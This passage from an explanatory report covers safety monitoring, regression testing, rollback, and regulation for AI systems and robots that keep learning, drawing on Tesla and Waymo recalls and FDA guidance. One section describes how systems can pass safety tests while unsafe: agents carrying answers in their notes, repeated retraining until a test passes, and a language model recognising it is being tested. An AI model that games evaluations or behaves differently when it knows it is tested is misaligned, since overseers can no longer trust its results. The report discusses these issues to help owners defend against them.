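Most recent monitors for robots look for signs of failure during a single task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, which checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a model that interprets video to judge whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) instead reads the internal signals of the robot's policy, an approach that needs little computing power.

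Such monitors need a threshold too. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it from successful runs, and its monitor raises an alarm when recent observations and actions deviate too far from those runs. If the policy then retrains, its normal movements and internal signals may change, and the old threshold may no longer fit. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies how to keep failure detectors reliable when conditions change on site, but a changing policy is a further difficulty.

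These monitors also mostly predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will do so safely.

### Rare events and harms nobody records

Statistical alarms rely on counting errors, so they work poorly when each error is a disaster. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100,000 encounters, and an update raises the rate to one in 10,000. At the new rate, the gambler's money grows fastest with a bet that multiplies it by about ten at each collision and reduces it slightly after every safe encounter. Even if the gambler starts afresh at the update, the money cannot reach ten units before the second collision, which takes 20,000 encounters on average.

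An owner can count near misses instead, such as passing within half a metre of a person, because they happen more often than collisions. This helps only if near misses and collisions continue to rise and fall together. A robot that learned to keep its distance from most people, but no longer detected those in padded suits, could have fewer near misses and more collisions.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group, such as the people in dark suits. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality in one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that combined all topics never did. Separate monitors must share the allowance for false alarms. With 20 groups and a total allowance of 10%, each gambler must reach 200 units instead of ten, which takes about 2.3 times as many cases from its group. The owner must also choose the groups in advance, and might not think to include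 people in padded suits until someone had been hurt.

Live data come only from the conditions the system currently encounters. If the robot moves to the cold store and loses the ability to recognise yellow vests, an alarm there may not go off until someone in a yellow vest walks in. Detecting the loss earlier requires tests on saved cases from the old warehouse.

Finally, the guarantees cover only recorded errors. A hospital may not learn that a classifier missed a tumour until months later, long after the version responsible was replaced. The warehouse robot records nothing when its detector misses a person, so its recorded violation rate can fall while the robot becomes more dangerous.

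## Repeating safety tests and undoing updates

The warehouse robot's owner can test each new version in the old conditions, rather than wait for live data to show that a safety property has been lost. The owner can check each version against an unchanged copy of the verified system or a fixed set of tests.

### Comparing each version with a frozen reference

Suppose the robots working among people stay unchanged during the day while a separate trial copy learns from their records. The copy replaces the working version only after passing a series of tests. Each part of this arrangement catches different losses of safety properties.

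- A fixed test set that the system never learns from reveals forgetting. For the robot, it might contain recordings of people in yellow vests on the dry floor of the old warehouse.
- Staged situations reveal losses that ordinary work would rarely expose. Staff can push a dummy out from behind a shelf 300 times in a week, even if a real person steps out like that only once a year. Unusual starting points would also have exposed the hidden losses in Poisoned Apple.
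- The trial copy keeps a failed version away from people, which protects safety during adaptation. It can also receive live camera images while software records its proposed actions without carrying them out. This may reveal that it misses people in padded suits, though not what would have happened after a wrong move.
- Saved versions let the owner work out which update caused a loss, and give the owner something to go back to. For a language agent, each saved version has to include the memory, tools, workflow and instructions as well as the weights, since notes alone can weaken refusals.
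- A rule for going back deals with losses that appear only after release. It might require the whole fleet to return to the previous version after two speeding incidents in a day. If nobody has written the rule in advance, staff have to decide while deliveries are piling up.

The owner should compare each new version with both the released version and the version before it. If a robot speeds past people in 1% of encounters and each update adds 0.1 percentage points, a comparison with the previous version would almost never detect the change, but the rate would reach 3% after 20 updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends both comparisons for medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

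### How many tests are enough

The owner needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot speeds past people in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials when none fail. If one trial fails, the owner needs about 4,750 trials in total.

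Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. Suppose a language model gives unsafe answers to a share p₁ of harmful requests before an update and p₂ afterwards. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \, \bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Setting z_α to 1.64 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With these settings, the owner needs about 600 prompts per version to detect a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 3%. The older version would give about six unsafe answers and the newer one about 18.

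Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the owner can look only at the answers that changed. If an update makes another 2% of answers unsafe and fixes none, about 340 prompts are enough. The reduction is smaller for a model whose answers to the same prompt vary randomly.

False alarms also add up. If the owner runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

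$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

An owner who goes back to an earlier version after every alarm would therefore discard some perfectly good updates.

### When updates arrive every hour

A system that updates hourly needs 8,760 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, about 438 would raise an alarm even if no update did harm. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but each test then needs more prompts to have the same chance of detecting a real loss. The table shows roughly how many prompts are needed to detect a rise from 1% to 3% with 80% probability.

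| New version released | False alarms a year at the 5% level | Prompts per test to allow one false alarm a year | Prompts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 438 | 2,000 | 17.5 million |
| Every day | 18 | 1,300 | 470,000 |
| Every week | 2.6 | 830 | 43,000 |

A language model may be able to answer 2,000 prompts in an hour, but 3,000 physical trials at one minute each would take a single robot 50 hours. A robot that updates hourly would have changed 50 times by the end of the test. The owner has to freeze the version under test, use many robots at once, or do most of the testing in a simulator.

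Batching updates makes this easier. The trial copy can keep learning every hour, while the owner tests and releases only one version a day. The working robots then receive each improvement up to a day late. If the daily version fails, the owner must also find out which of the 24 updates was responsible. Testing the version from the middle of the day shows which half contains the harmful update, and repeating this finds it in at most five tests, as long as the loss persists once it appears.

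Different parts can also change at different rates. A warehouse robot could update its map every hour and its person detector once a month, after a much longer test. This works only if map changes can't affect how the robot detects people and brakes for them.

### How a system can pass and still be unsafe

Old tests measure whether the robot still behaves safely in the old conditions, but not whether that behaviour carries over to the cold store, which needs its own tests with separate results. Some old tests, like old training records, may also need correcting, or a robot will score worse for having learned to brake earlier on ice.

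An agent that takes notes during a safety test may pass the next one because its notes contain the answers. The owner can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent, then deleting the copy and its notes. The owner must also keep the test records out of later training data.

Developers can leak information about a test into the system without copying any data, by adjusting the system until it passes. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about it. One way is to reserve some tests for rare use and replace the others regularly.

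Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test. Suppose a test detects 80% of harmful updates, and a system automatically retrains and tries again after each failure. If the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten harmful versions will pass. The FDA guidance recommends that a manufacturer record a failure it can't resolve and abandon the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the planned change.

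Newer language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. This also makes versions harder to compare, since a model that has become better at recognising tests may score higher without being any safer in use. Tests based on real requests are harder to recognise, but an owner can't assume that a model treats them as real.

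### What going back cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of an agent changes only what it does next. The agent may already have deleted emails, granted refunds or sent private records to strangers. A backup can restore the emails, but it can't undo the disclosure of the records. For actions that can't be undone, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on a rollback.

Undoing only part of an update can leave the cause of a fault in place. If the owner restores an agent's weights but keeps the notes it wrote while it was misbehaving, the agent will continue to read those notes. Nobody has tested the old weights with the new notes, either. In a fleet that pools its experience, the faulty version's records may still be in the shared training data and could cause the same fault after the next update.

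The conditions may also have changed since the owner saved the earlier version. An insulin pump that returned to its first-day settings would calculate doses from body weight alone, discarding months of adaptation to its user. A robot whose brakes had worn since the save would brake too late under the restored version. The owner therefore has to test the restored version under current conditions and needs a plan for when no saved version is safe, such as stopping the robot or limiting its speed.

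### Tesla's update of October 2021

Two cases from US regulators' records show how faults appear after an update and how companies respond. Both concern updates that the manufacturer wrote and sent to its vehicles, not cars that changed themselves on site.

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing a trial version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, 2021), the update could interrupt communication between two chips when the car woke from a standby mode. The networks that process video then ran irregularly and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason.

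Drivers began to report the problem on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. By evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. They tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

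The quick withdrawal worked well, but switching off automatic braking left those drivers without protection from real collisions until the correction arrived. A rule for undoing updates should therefore specify which safety functions must remain on.

The case also shows how large a trial may need to be. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report, and a 95% chance would have required about 900 cars. If someone had thought to stage a test in which cars woke from standby with traffic nearby, it could have found the fault with far fewer cars.

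### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a taxi that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly register as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The features had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases. A test of the new prediction method alone might have missed the fault, because it arose from the interaction between the new method and the older features.

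Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from NHTSA, records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo found the cause that month and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

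The correction therefore reached every vehicle eight weeks after the first known case, whereas Tesla had begun sending its correction within two days. One likely reason is that a driver immediately notices a car braking for no reason, while a driverless taxi may have nobody inside to report that it has passed a bus.

Waymo said its software changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But its taxis continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The taxi stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus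 with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

This failure happened differently from the one in the recall. The taxi could have passed a test that only recreated the original fault, because it did stop and wait for an answer. The safety property is that the taxi doesn't pass the bus, so a test also has to include the remote assistant.

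In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo had reported the correction complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it.

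A separate recall in May 2026 covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might drive into standing water. Waymo had no software fix ready, so it restricted where and when the vehicles could drive, according to NHTSA (2026).

Both companies' task was easier because they knew which software each car was running. If each of the 11,728 Teslas had learned separately, every car could have had a different version. Reproducing the fault in one car would not have shown which others had it, and a single correction might not have worked on all of them.

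### Which changes need fresh approval

Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device in the US must apply to the FDA again. This is impractical for a system that updates every day. Manufacturers can therefore submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

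The FDA guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects a share of real emergencies within a set margin of the original device's share. Because each update is compared with the original device, small losses from successive updates can't add up to more than that margin.

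Suppose the retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. This is an improvement, but the existing plan contains no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise the ability. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes this change, but the manufacturer has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in the plan, so it must also apply again.

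The FDA says it will consider plans that cover devices that update themselves automatically and devices that adapt differently at each hospital. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the automatic updates may change, and asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. These are recommendations, although the FDA's power to approve the plans comes from a law passed in 2022.

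The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance is final and keeps the same three parts. Rules for newer kinds of AI are still developing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It has also made AI a priority for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of regulators has issued its own guidance on change plans for medical software.

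The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later uses. These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

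Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, as a different problem from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. Neither document is binding. The European paper would not cover an adaptive controller like the one in the X-15-3, which kept adjusting itself throughout the flight.
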